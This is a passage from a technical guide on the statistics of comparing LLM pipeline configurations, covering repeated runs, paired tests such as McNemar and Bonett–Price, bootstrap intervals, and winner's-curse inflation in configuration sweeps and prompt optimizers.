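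Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating the two variances from a pilot of two or three runs. When they estimated the ceiling from such a pilot on half of their problems and checked it on the other half, the average error was 0.18 to 0.27. That is large for a median ceiling of 1.34, where only the 0.34 above 1 reflects run noise. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.16, because the remaining error came from having so few problems. A pilot is therefore precise enough to show whether σ_r² is several times larger or smaller than σ_q², but not to help a team choose between six runs and eight.

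The handbook team might run both configurations three times and estimate how much of the variance comes from repeated runs (σ_r²) and how much from differences between questions (σ_q²). If σ_r² is at least as large as σ_q², the team could go to five or more runs. If σ_r² is much smaller, it should stop at three and write more questions. It can keep the three pilot runs in the final average, provided that it chooses the number of runs, K, based on the variances and not on which configuration is ahead.

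More runs can't make up for too few questions if the result has to hold for new questions. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the required runs only when σ_q² is zero, so the analysis appears to treat the 500 tasks as fixed. If the choice of tasks contributed a standard error of 0.5 points, no number of runs would detect a 1-point gain with 80% power, because that level of power requires a total standard error below 0.36 points.

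A run should also include everything the live pipeline does. Averaging over runs estimates how often a single answer is right, but some pipelines generate several answers and return the most common one, which can change the comparison. Wang gives the example of two models that are right 60% and 90% of the time on every question. With enough votes, both reach 100% and the gap disappears.

### Why the answers can't be pooled

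Five runs of A on 50 questions produce 250 answers. Using 250 as the sample size in the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/250) = 2.5 points, which is wrong for both of the accuracies the team might want to estimate.

Five answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the pooled formula understates the standard error for new questions like these 50. The correct method averages the five scores for each question and calculates the standard error from the spread of the 50 averages, which gives 4.8 points. For this fixed set of 50, only the run variance counts, and the standard error is √(0.058/250) = 1.5 points. The pooled figure is about half the correct value for new questions and 1.7 times the correct value for the fixed set.

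Zhou and colleagues found errors of this size throughout their data. The pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed 99. For GPT-4.1 it was 8.6 points wide, but the correct width was 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 for the fixed 99. In their simulations, pooled 95% intervals contained the accuracy on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. When they compared neighboring models in their ranking with a method that accounts for repeated questions, they couldn't tell the two models apart in 12 of the 15 pairs.

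Miller and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) both recommend averaging the runs within each question before computing the standard error, and the same applies to paired differences. Pooling the 250 differences from the 50-question example would give a standard error of 2.8 points in both columns, but the correct values are 3.8 and 5.8.

Statistical software can hide a milder form of this error. The documentation of vitals, an evaluation package from the tidyverse project, compares three models on 25 questions about R programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest estimate after one run, but a Claude Sonnet model had the highest after three. The standard error of a model's effect fell from about 0.52 to 0.39 on the log-odds scale, and neither analysis found a clear winner. The 0.39 is probably too small, because the analysis allows for questions that are hard for every model but not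 for questions that suit one model. It therefore treats three runs of the same model on such a question as independent evidence.

### Repeating only some of the questions

People are most tempted to rerun a test when a result looks wrong. Suppose A misses a few easy questions, and someone reruns all of A's failures once and counts any that now pass. If A has probability p of answering a question correctly, it fails and then passes with probability (1 − p)p, which is the question's run variance. A's average run variance is 0.058, so the second attempts add about 2.9 right answers. This raises A's expected score from 40 to about 43, which is B's score, without any change to A.

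Averaging the two attempts instead of keeping the better one halves this bias but doesn't remove it, because lucky passes are never rerun. Rerunning the failures of both configurations still biases the comparison, because the score of the configuration with more run variance rises more. A retry is fair only if the live pipeline also makes it, without seeing the reference answer. The retry is then part of the configuration and should happen in every run.

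Stopping when the results look favorable has a similar effect. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a team that prefers B repeats the test until B's average is ahead, giving up after five runs. Ignoring ties, B will finish ahead about 75% of the time instead of 50%. Even if each run is valid, the comparison is biased because the team used the results to choose when to stop.

A team that can't repeat the full test set can repeat a random part of it. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team with 880 coding tasks and a limit of 1,100 answers. The team runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, choosing all the runs before seeing any result. It averages within each task so that a task with two runs doesn't count double. The 220 pairs show how often a second run disagrees with the first, which one run per task can't show. In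 tests on recorded results, this design gave narrower intervals than 1,100 answers drawn at random from the planned runs for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. The intervals are for the average over the planned runs of these tasks, not for performance on new tasks.

Repeating the least predictable questions more often can also make sense. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, describes a way to do this called Neyman allocation. The team first asks every question a few times, then divides the remaining runs in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's scores, so questions with consistent results get few or no further runs.

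This is much better than rerunning failures, but counting the pilot answers toward the score can bias it. Suppose a question has an 80% chance of success and the pilot has two runs. There is a 64% chance that both answers are right, in which case the question gets no more runs and keeps a score of 100%. There is a 32% chance that one is right and one is wrong, and many more runs then bring the score close to 80%. There is a 4% chance that both are wrong, which leaves the score at zero. On average the question scores 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.80, or about 90%. To avoid this bias, the team can use the pilot only to set the number of runs, give every question at least one new run, and average only the new runs.

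### Planning a single launch

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, August 2026) shows how to rule out selective reruns. The study compared three commercial RAG products and a model without retrieval by asking each system 1,000 factual questions three times. A panel of three judges graded the answers. The total API cost was under $900.

They debugged the whole procedure before the main test by running it on 107 difficult questions from earlier pilots. Once it worked, they ran it twice more to check that the scores were stable. This exposed five defects, including a broken classifier that would have counted every refusal to answer as a wrong answer. Three repeats of the main test would all have contained that error.

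Then the three researchers froze the configuration and launched the main test once, with three planned repeats. Their rules forbade any rerun prompted by a result, and they logged and disclosed anomalies instead of patching them. They had also decided in advance what to do if a judge ran out of quota. When that happened, they collected the missing votes the next day from the stored prompts, without generating new answers. The late votes changed 12 grades, 10 of them in favor of CustomGPT.ai, which employs the researchers. The company's product did not come first on the study's main measure, but readers would still have had good reason to distrust the correction if the rule had not been fixed beforehand.

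The repeats probably added little precision to this study. Only about 1% to 3% of the outcomes on individual questions changed from one repeat to the next, so there was little run-to-run noise to average out. The repeats did show that the ranking was the same all three times, which the researchers could not have known from one run.

The handbook team could use the same protocol on a much smaller scale. It would debug on questions outside the test set, write down n, K and the rule for outages, and start all the runs together. Five runs of two configurations on 50 questions produce 500 answers, which would cost about $40 at the study's average price per answer.

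## Testing the difference between two configurations

Once all the planned runs have finished, the team averages each configuration's scores on each question over its K runs, then subtracts A's average from B's. The average of these differences over all n questions is B's lead, and the team calculates an interval for it from how much the differences vary between questions. If A answers the parental-leave question correctly in three of five runs and B in all five, that question contributes one difference of 0.4. Counting the five runs as separate results would repeat the pooling error.

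With one run of each configuration, the first step drops out and four counts hold all the information. Suppose the handbook team runs A and B once on 50 new questions:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| A wrong | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 41 | 9 | 50 |

A scores 76% and B 82% on the same 50 questions. The paired difference, B minus A, is +1 on seven questions, −1 on four and 0 on the other 39, so B leads by 3/50, or 6 points. The variance of the differences is 11/50 − 0.06² = 0.216, and the standard error of the lead is √(0.216/50) = 6.6 points. The rough 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 6.6, or −7 to +19 points, so B could plausibly be somewhat worse than A or much better.

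If the team had ignored the pairing, it would have added the variances of the two separate scores:

√(0.76 × 0.24/50 + 0.82 × 0.18/50) = 8.1 points.

An unpaired comparison would need about 76 questions to match the precision of the paired comparison with 50. Pairing only requires keeping the score of every question. The formula assumes that questions are independent, so a team with several questions per document needs the clustered standard error instead.

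### McNemar's test

The interval above uses a normal approximation, which is rough with only 11 discordant questions. McNemar's test doesn't need that approximation. It leaves out the 39 questions on which A and B had the same result because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they give no information about a difference between the two. If A and B are equally good, which one answers a discordant question correctly is like the flip of a fair coin.

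B won 7 of the 11 discordant questions. If the two configurations were equally good, each of these questions would be like a fair coin flip. Of the 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible sequences of 11 flips, 330 + 165 + 55 + 11 + 1 = 562 have at least seven heads, so the chance of B winning at least seven questions is 562/2,048, or 27%. A is equally likely to win at least seven, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 562/2,048, or 0.55. Two equally good configurations with 11 discordant questions would therefore differ by three or more questions over half the time.

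This exact test is somewhat too cautious because it can produce only a few p-values. With 11 discordant questions, a 9–2 split gives p = 0.065 and a 10–1 split gives p = 0.012, with nothing in between. A team that uses the 5% threshold will therefore declare a false difference only 1.2% of the time, but it will also miss more real ones. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.39 for 7–4 and 0.039 for 9–2, which makes 9–2 significant at the 5% threshold. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe it as a balance between exact tests that are too conservative and approximate ones that often exceed their stated error rate.

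The mid-p test's false-positive rate can also slightly exceed 5%. With exactly 11 discordant questions, it is 6.5%. But the number of discordant questions varies between test sets, and the average rate is lower. In Arawjo's simulations with 50 questions from real benchmarks, mid-p had a false-positive rate of 3.9% and the exact test 2.1%. Across all test sizes and benchmarks, mid-p detected 34% of the real differences and the exact test 29%.

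When there are many discordant questions, most software replaces the coin-flip calculation with

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c),

where b and c are the numbers of questions that only one configuration got right. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The handbook result gives (3 − 1)²/11 = 0.36. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, switches from the exact test to this formula at 25 discordant questions.

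McNemar's test only works for right-or-wrong scores, so it can't use a difference of 0.4. For fractional scores, *evalci* offers a sign-flip test, which extends the same idea. If A and B are interchangeable on a question, a difference of +0.4 was as likely as −0.4. The program randomly flips the signs of the differences thousands of times and counts how often their average is at least as large as the observed average.

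### Comparing two error bars by eye

Overlap between error bars is the wrong test of whether two systems differ, though charts usually show a separate bar for each system and readers check whether they overlap. On the handbook test, A's 95% interval is 64% to 88% and B's is 71% to 93%. The intervals overlap and the difference is not significant, but the overlap doesn't show that.

Suppose B had answered correctly every question that A did, plus seven more. A would still have 38 right and B would have 45, with intervals of 64% to 88% and 82% to 98%, which also overlap. But if the configurations were equally good, the probability of all seven discordant questions favouring the same one would be 2/2⁷ = 0.016. The separate intervals include the variation in question difficulty, and pairing cancels most of it. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Error bars* give a more extreme example,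 in which model A's error is 0.1 lower than B's on every one of 1,000 test cases. A would certainly be better, even if the standard error of each model's average were 0.5.

Even when two scores are independent, requiring their 95% confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict. If both scores have the same standard error, the intervals just touch when the scores are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one score, so the gap is 2.77 standard errors of the difference, and p is about 0.006. A team that follows this rule uses a threshold of about 0.6% while believing it uses 5%. *ActReview* (2026), a paper on generating peer reviews, avoids strong claims from small differences when the confidence intervals overlap. This is cautious, but it can miss real differences that a paired interval would have shown.

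Many charts draw error bars that extend only one standard error each way, covering about 68% of a normal distribution, and these have the opposite problem. Two such bars just touch when the scores are 1.41 standard errors of the difference apart, where p is 0.16 if the scores are unrelated. A clear gap between the bars may therefore be noise. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* found that AI companies usually draw error bars this way when they include any. DeepMind reported accuracy plus or minus a standard error for a mathematics system, and Anthropic said that some bars came from bootstrap sampling but not whether they showed a standard error or an interval. METR, which evaluates AI models, was the only group in the post to plot 95% intervals.

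For two configurations, the more useful chart has one bar, the 95% interval for B's lead, drawn next to a line at zero.

### Intervals that work with few questions

Bowyer and colleagues used simulated tests to get their figure of 92.5% for nominal 95% intervals at 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one they generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all, and measured each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true accuracy. The normal approximation's coverage was below the nominal level at every size. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some of its intervals extended beyond 100%, and others had zero width because the model had a perfect score.

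The Wilson interval avoids both failures. Its ends are the two values of the true accuracy p that satisfy

(p̂ − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n,

where p̂ is the observed accuracy and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving this quadratic equation for p gives

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For A's 38 out of 50, that gives 63% to 86%. The interval isn't centered on 76%, because the formula pulls its middle slightly toward 50%.

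The Bayesian alternative starts by treating every accuracy between 0% and 100% as equally plausible. After r right and w wrong answers, the plausible accuracies follow a Beta(1 + r, 1 + w) distribution, and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For A, the distribution is Beta(39, 13) and the interval is again 63% to 86%, while for 20 right out of 20 the interval is 84% to 99.9%. Both methods take one line of code in the SciPy library, and both had close to the right coverage in the simulations, even with few questions.

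Bowyer and colleagues also built a Bayesian interval for two systems, A and B, that answer the same questions. They draw 10,000 combinations of an accuracy for A, an accuracy for B and a correlation between them. They weight each combination by how probable it makes the four observed counts, then compute the interval for the difference in accuracy from the weighted sample. The Bayesian interval did about as well as the ordinary paired interval when the two systems were equally accurate, and was more reliable when their accuracies were further apart.

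A Bayesian analysis can estimate how likely it is that B is better, which is what most teams want to know. A simple version starts by treating all possible shares of the four outcomes (both right, only A, only B, neither) as equally plausible. With 7 questions against 4, it gives B an 81% chance of being the better configuration. This doesn't contradict the p-value of 0.55, which is the probability of a lead at least this large, in either direction, if there were no difference. But the 81% depends on the starting assumption. A team that has tried many small changes to passage length and seen little effect should expect the two configurations to be nearly equal, so for practical purposes 81% is too encouraging.

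Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation is good enough when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how large n must be for a given test, and that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse when n is large.

### Paired scores with 15 to 100 questions

Bowyer and colleagues tested few competing methods for paired scores, but Arawjo compared about a dozen on simulated tests of 15 to 100 questions. Some of the data were synthetic and designed to be difficult for the methods. In one case, two systems differed on 8% of the questions, and the same system scored higher each time. The rest of the data were random subsets of real benchmark results, with the average over the full benchmark treated as the true value.

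For paired right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which is the ordinary paired interval with a small correction. The team adds two imaginary questions to its results, one that only A gets right and one that only B gets right. If a and b are the real numbers of such questions, the interval is

D ± 1.96 × √((S − D²)/(n + 2)),

where D = (b − a)/(n + 2) and S = (a + b + 2)/(n + 2). With a = 4 and b = 7, D is 3/52 and S is 13/52, and the interval runs from −8 to +19 points. The correction hardly changes this result, but it matters when discordant questions are rare. If A and B agreed on all 50 questions, the ordinary interval would run from 0 to 0, and the Bonett–Price interval would run from −5 to +5 points.

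The Bonett–Price interval contained the true difference at least 90% of the time in every simulated setting. The paired Bayesian interval from Bowyer and colleagues did so at least 89% of the time. One other method gave narrower intervals with the right coverage on average, but its coverage fell to 80% in the worst case, so Arawjo rejected it.

Scores with more than two values need other methods. For scores anywhere between 0 and 1, such as METEOR or the share of supported claims, Arawjo recommends a t interval calculated on a transformed scale, which keeps the ends of the interval within the possible range. For ratings from 1 to 5, Arawjo recommends a Bayesian interval that starts from weak assumptions about the average difference and its spread. To get p-values for either kind of score, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the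 total rank of those favoring A with the total rank of those favoring B.

The plain paired t interval is easier to explain and performed nearly as well. It is the average difference plus or minus t standard errors, where t is 2.01 for 50 questions instead of 1.96. On average it contained the true difference 94.9% of the time for scores between 0 and 1 and 94.7% of the time for ratings, but in the worst case for ratings its coverage was 74%. It is probably safe to use when the differences are reasonably spread out.

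The confidence interval and the significance test can disagree when a result is close to the threshold. *TEMPER* (2026), which added emotional wording to reasoning problems, reports a significant McNemar result for one model even though the bootstrap interval touched zero. Arawjo chose the mid-p test partly because the Wilcoxon test disagreed with the Bonett–Price interval about three times as often as the mid-p test did. A team should choose whether to base its decision on the interval or the test before looking at either.

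### The dispute over the bootstrap

The bootstrap gives an interval for B's lead without a formula. A program draws 50 questions at random with replacement from the 50 handbook questions, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates B's lead on this new set, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the leads. The resampled sets stand in for other test sets the team might have written. For the handbook data, the result is very close to the interval from the formula, since both depend on the same 50 differences.

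In July 2026, engineers at the job-search company Indeed recommended the bootstrap as the default for language-model tests with repeated runs. It should resample whole questions, keeping together all of a question's runs and, in a comparison, both configurations' answers. In their simulations, a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% labeled 100, 200 or 400 inputs five times each. The bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy 94.8% to 95.8% of the time.

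The engineers also found that some reasonable-looking variants fail. One draws questions and then draws again among each question's runs, which counts run variance twice. With 200 questions, its intervals were about 30% wider than necessary. Another first takes a majority vote over each question's runs. Its intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, because a majority vote among five answers is right more often than a single answer.

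Indeed argues for the bootstrap mainly because it is convenient. The normal approximation worked equally well for accuracy, with 94.7% coverage on 200 inputs, against 95.2% for the bootstrap. But a team that also measures average cost, or a metric that isn't a simple average over questions, would need a new formula each time. With the bootstrap, it would only need to recalculate the metric. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used the bootstrap, keeping all five forecasts for each question together when resampling. Training a model on the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, lowered that error by 0.021, with a 95% interval of 0.012 to 0.031.

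Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 questions. The bootstrap can only resample the differences observed in the test. For the two systems that differ on 8% of the questions, always in favor of the same one, a 15-question test has a 29% chance of containing no discordant question. Every resampled difference is then zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero, although the true difference is 8 points.

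The simulations show how quickly this problem shrinks. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true paired difference for right-or-wrong scores:

| Questions | Bootstrap, synthetic data | Bootstrap, real benchmarks | Bonett–Price, synthetic data | Bonett–Price, real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.9% | 83.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| 30 | 76.4% | 91.0% | 98.3% | 97.5% |
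| 50 | 82.8% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| 80 | 87.2% | 94.9% | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| 100 | 88.6% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 96.8% |

Arawjo writes that no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage on paired right-or-wrong scores, even at 100 questions. That is true of the synthetic data, but on real benchmarks the ordinary bootstrap reached it at about 80 questions. Indeed's tests covered only sets of 100 or more inputs, one level of accuracy, and the score of a single system, so the two sources barely contradict each other. For ordinary results and 100 or more questions, the choice of method makes little difference. The bootstrap's coverage is clearly too low at 15 or 30 questions, and the method is unsafe at any size in the table when nearly all the discordant questions favor one side. The problem is smaller for scores between 0 and 1, with 94.2% coverage on synthetic data at 50 questions.

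The BCa bootstrap, a popular refinement, adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew. On small paired right-or-wrong tests, its coverage was worse than the ordinary bootstrap's, at 91.5% against 93.5% for 50 questions from real benchmarks. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for large evaluations, describes BCa's coverage as better. For accuracy, Indeed found no measurable difference between the two methods, and for Cohen's κ it found a slight improvement with BCa. BCa probably does worse on the smallest tests because it estimates its adjustments from the same few questions.

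The handbook team should use the Bonett–Price interval if it runs each configuration once on its 50 questions. With five runs of each configuration, the difference on each question is an average and can take values other than −1, 0 and +1, and Arawjo has not yet published simulations of repeated runs. In that case, it is reasonable to use either a paired t interval on the 50 averaged differences or a bootstrap that resamples whole questions. If these two intervals differ noticeably, there are probably too few informative questions to trust either.

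An interval for the difference between two configurations does not show why they differ. Indeed applied its method to 717 biology questions, which several models answered five times with step-by-step reasoning and five times directly. For Llama 3 8B, reasoning lowered accuracy by 17.4 points, with an interval of 14.8 to 19.9. But the scoring program counted answers in the wrong format as incorrect, and 31% of the model's reasoned answers were in the wrong format, compared with 2% of its direct ones. The difference in accuracy is real, but much of it may be unrelated to how well the model can answer biology questions.

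### A medical comparison

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, April 2026) shows the paired analysis at a larger scale. It compares the effect of adding retrieval to a small medical pipeline against that of replacing a general model (Gemma 3 4B) with a version trained on medical text (MedGemma 4B). All four combinations answered the same 1,273 exam questions three times each, and the majority answer counted. Voting can change what a test measures, but it made little difference here because the repeated answers agreed at least 99% of the time.

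The intervals below come from applying the handbook formula to the published counts.

| Change | Questions gained | Questions lost | Difference in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add retrieval to the general model | 156 | 145 | +0.9 (−1.8 to +3.5) | 0.56 |
| Add retrieval to the medical model | 124 | 148 | −1.9 (−4.4 to +0.7) | 0.16 |
| Switch to the medical model, without retrieval | 231 | 144 | +6.8 (+3.9 to +9.8) | <0.0001 |
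| Switch to the medical model, with retrieval | 191 | 139 | +4.1 (+1.3 to +6.9) | 0.005 |

Retrieval had no significant effect on either model, but changing the model had a significant effect both with and without retrieval. There were enough questions to conclude that this retriever is unlikely to add more than about 3.5 points on similar questions, so a team that needed 5 points could stop working on it.

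Retrieval changed the outcome on 301 questions, nearly a quarter of the test, and repeated runs agreed closely enough that few of those changes were random. The retrieved passages helped about as often as they hurt, so the accuracies of the two versions, 46.4% and 47.3%, don't show how much retrieval changed. A pipeline that could tell when to use the passages might do better than either version.

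A significant result for one change and a non-significant result for another don't by themselves prove that the first change is better. That takes a direct comparison, which Buskila also made. Only the medical model without retrieval was right on 255 questions, and only the general model with retrieval was right on 179, which gives the medical model a lead of 6 points (p = 0.0003). Separate error bars can be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. The intervals for the two systems in that row, 44.6% to 50.0% and 48.6% to 54.1%, overlap, although the paired difference is clearly significant.

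These results come from one exam, one collection of documents and two small models, and a better retriever might well have helped. The size of the test also mattered a great deal. With 50 questions and the same proportions, switching to the medical model would have gained about nine correct answers and lost about six, for which McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.61.

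## Choosing among many configurations

Suppose the handbook team tries twelve equally good configurations, with different passage lengths, prompts and models, and runs each one once on the same 50 questions. Any two of them score differently on about 20% of the questions, so the standard error of the difference between their overall scores is √(0.20/50), or 6.3 points. On average, the top score will be about 7 points above the mean of the twelve by luck alone, which is more than B's 6-point lead over A in the original comparison.

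### How luck inflates the top score

Noise that all twelve scores share, such as the effect of an easy set of questions, doesn't change their ranking, so only the noise specific to each configuration can affect it. The difference between two configurations' scores contains two of these independent noise terms, so its variance is twice that of one term. Since the difference has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, each term has a standard deviation of 6.3/√2, or 4.5 points.

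Let Φ(x) be the chance that a normally distributed score is less than x standard deviations above its mean. The chance that all twelve scores are below that point is Φ(x)¹². At x = 1.59, Φ(x) is 0.944 and 0.944¹² is 0.50, so half of all sweeps have a top score at least 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. The average top score is slightly higher, at 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 4.5 points, that is 1.63 × 4.5 = 7.3 points.

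| Equally good configurations | Expected maximum in standard deviations | With 50 questions | With 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 12 | 1.63 | 7.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 10.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 2.75 | 12.3 points | 6.1 points |

This excess is called selection optimism. *BRIDGE* (2026) points out that the score of a configuration fixed in advance is unbiased, but the winner's score is the highest of many noisy ones. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Xu and colleagues give the same rule for leaderboards, where halving the number of tasks multiplies the bias by about √2.

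### A wrong score and a wrong choice

Real configurations differ in quality, so the best one needs less luck to win. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (October 2026) measured how much this matters in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. They took one 7-billion-parameter model and varied its temperature (0 or 0.7), the number of examples in the prompt (none or five) and whether it reasoned step by step, giving eight configurations. They scored all eight on 4,000 MMLU-Pro questions and treated those scores as the true accuracies. Then they drew 20,000 small test sets from the same questions and picked a winner on each. They did the same with smaller pools of questions from other benchmarks.

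Every test set had 64 questions. Either all eight configurations answered all 64, or each answered its own 8.

| Benchmark | Questions | Winner's score minus the best true accuracy | Best true accuracy minus the winner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 64 shared | 3.1 points | 0.4 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 8 separate | 18.9 points | 2.5 points |
| MATH-500 | 64 shared | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 8 separate | 13.7 points | 1.4 points |
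| GSM8K | 64 shared | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 8 separate | 6.9 points | 0.5 points |

When the configurations shared the same MMLU-Pro questions, the winning score overstated the best available accuracy by 3.1 points, but the winner's true accuracy was only 0.4 points below the best. The second error is much smaller because a configuration usually has to be nearly as good as the best one to beat it by luck. Choosing a configuration that is half a point worse loses only half a point of accuracy, however much luck raised its score. If twelve configurations are equally good, choosing any of them loses no accuracy, but the winning score is still 7 points too high.

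A team that only needs to deploy one of the eight can accept a loss of 0.4 points. The inflated score does more harm when the team uses it to justify a more expensive pipeline or to set the standard that next month's version has to beat.

Giving each configuration separate questions inflated the winner's score much more than giving them all the same questions, because some configurations drew easier questions than others. Sharing the questions reduced the inflation in all 220 comparisons that were precise enough to show a difference. Part of this advantage arises because the shared design produces eight times as many answers from the same 64 questions.

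Choosing the wrong configuration could do more harm in other comparisons. All eight configurations used the same small model, and Viakhirev and colleagues reused one fixed set of recorded answers, so their figures don't include variance between runs. A pipeline whose answers vary from run to run would have larger errors of both kinds.

### Prompt optimizers

Automatic prompt optimizers run this kind of sweep by having a language model write new prompts, scoring them on a small validation set and keeping the best. In October 2026, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues tested two of these optimizers, GEPA and SkillOpt, in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026). GEPA has a model read the pipeline's mistakes and rewrite the prompt. SkillOpt edits a page of advice that accompanies the prompt, and accepts an edit only if the validation score rises.

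They also simulated what chance alone would produce. They shifted the measured differences between the old and new prompts to average zero, flipped their signs at random, and kept the best of as many simulated candidates as the optimizer had tried. They repeated this 20,000 times. The results below are for the model DeepSeek V4 Flash on MATH-500 and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents.

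| Optimizer and task | Candidates | Validation questions | Validation gain | Median gain from chance | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | +1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 100 | +6.0 | 1.9 | +4.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | +0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 50 | +6.0 | 6.2 | +0.4 |

The optimizers GEPA and SkillOpt both reported a 6.0-point gain on MATH-500. GEPA had tried three candidates on 100 questions, where chance alone would produce a gain that large less than 5% of the time. Most of its gain remained on 250 new questions. SkillOpt had tried twenty candidates on 50 questions, where chance alone typically produces a gain of 6.2 points, and its gain almost disappeared on new questions.

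Giummarra and colleagues also give a quick estimate of the selection noise, σ/√n × √(2 ln k), where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and k is the number of candidates. For GEPA, the estimate is 3.8 points on HotpotQA and 3.4 on MATH-500. The formula overestimates the noise when there are few candidates. With three, √(2 ln k) is 1.48, while the exact expected maximum is 0.85. GEPA's 1.3-point gain on HotpotQA was smaller than the noise by either method.

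A validation gain larger than the noise can still fail to carry over to new questions. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised the HotpotQA validation score by 15.6 points, but the score on new questions fell by 3.2 points. The skill page may have overfitted the validation questions. In the DeepSeek run, SkillOpt had accepted advice to include qualifiers, which produced answers like "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the reference was "8,211". The advice helped on a few validation questions but lost points on many others.

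Selection optimism can also make a good choice look bad. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) asked whether optimizers discard better prompts than they return. They examined 12 optimizer runs on detecting toxic comments in six languages and scored each prompt by its accuracy, from 0 to 1, in its worst language. The best prompt each run tried beat the one it returned by an average of 0.021 on the test data. But the comparison used the same data to pick the best prompt and to measure its lead, which biases the lead upward.

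They then used cross-fitting, picking the best prompt on one half of the test questions, measuring its lead on the other half, and repeating this with the halves swapped. The lead averaged −0.001 over 200 random splits, with a 95% interval of ±0.011. The apparent loss had come from selection, and the optimizers' choices were about as good as possible.

### Loops that keep every apparent gain

Some systems repeat the sweep many times, starting each round from the last winner, so a harmful change can become the basis for later ones. Suppose a new prompt lowers accuracy by 5 points and the standard error of the measured difference is also 5 points. The prompt will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain will average 2.6 points.

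Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops in which a small model rewrites its own instruction. Each round produces four rewrites, scores them on the same small set of questions, and keeps the best if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang also tested every final instruction on 600 questions that the loop had never used. After 20 rounds, the loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In separate runs, they scored every rewrite on the unused questions and found that only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were improvements.

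A loop's reported scores can rise steadily without any real improvement. When a newer model started from an already competent instruction, the reported gains from loops with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0 points.

In these loops, noise distorted the score and sometimes also led to a worse choice. On one of the tasks, TREC, the smallest model's real gain was 24.2 points with 256 selection questions but only 13.7 with 16. GEPA's real gains, by contrast, were about the same with 16 validation questions as with 256, but on TREC with 16, the reported gain was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2.

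Stricter acceptance rules did not help. One rule picked the best rewrite on half of the selection questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, this rule ended 1.6 points below the simple rule (standard error 1.2). Requiring a significant McNemar test lowered scores on TREC by 7 to 12 points, probably because a test on 16 questions misses most real improvements. A check outside the loop did help. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions, which removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

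### Shortlisting and confirming

The handbook team can still use its twelve-way sweep to find candidates, as long as the score it reports comes from other questions. It should list the configurations in advance, score them all on the same questions and keep several of the top scorers rather than only the winner. If one of the twelve is truly 5 points better than the rest, on 50 questions it will come first only about 34% of the time, but it will be among the top four about 73% of the time.

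The team then freezes the shortlist and runs it, along with A, on questions it has not used for any earlier choice. It should repeat these runs, which is practical now that few configurations remain. With 200 questions in all, it makes sense to use 50 for the sweep and 150 for the confirmation, because reporting a score requires more precision than choosing a shortlist.

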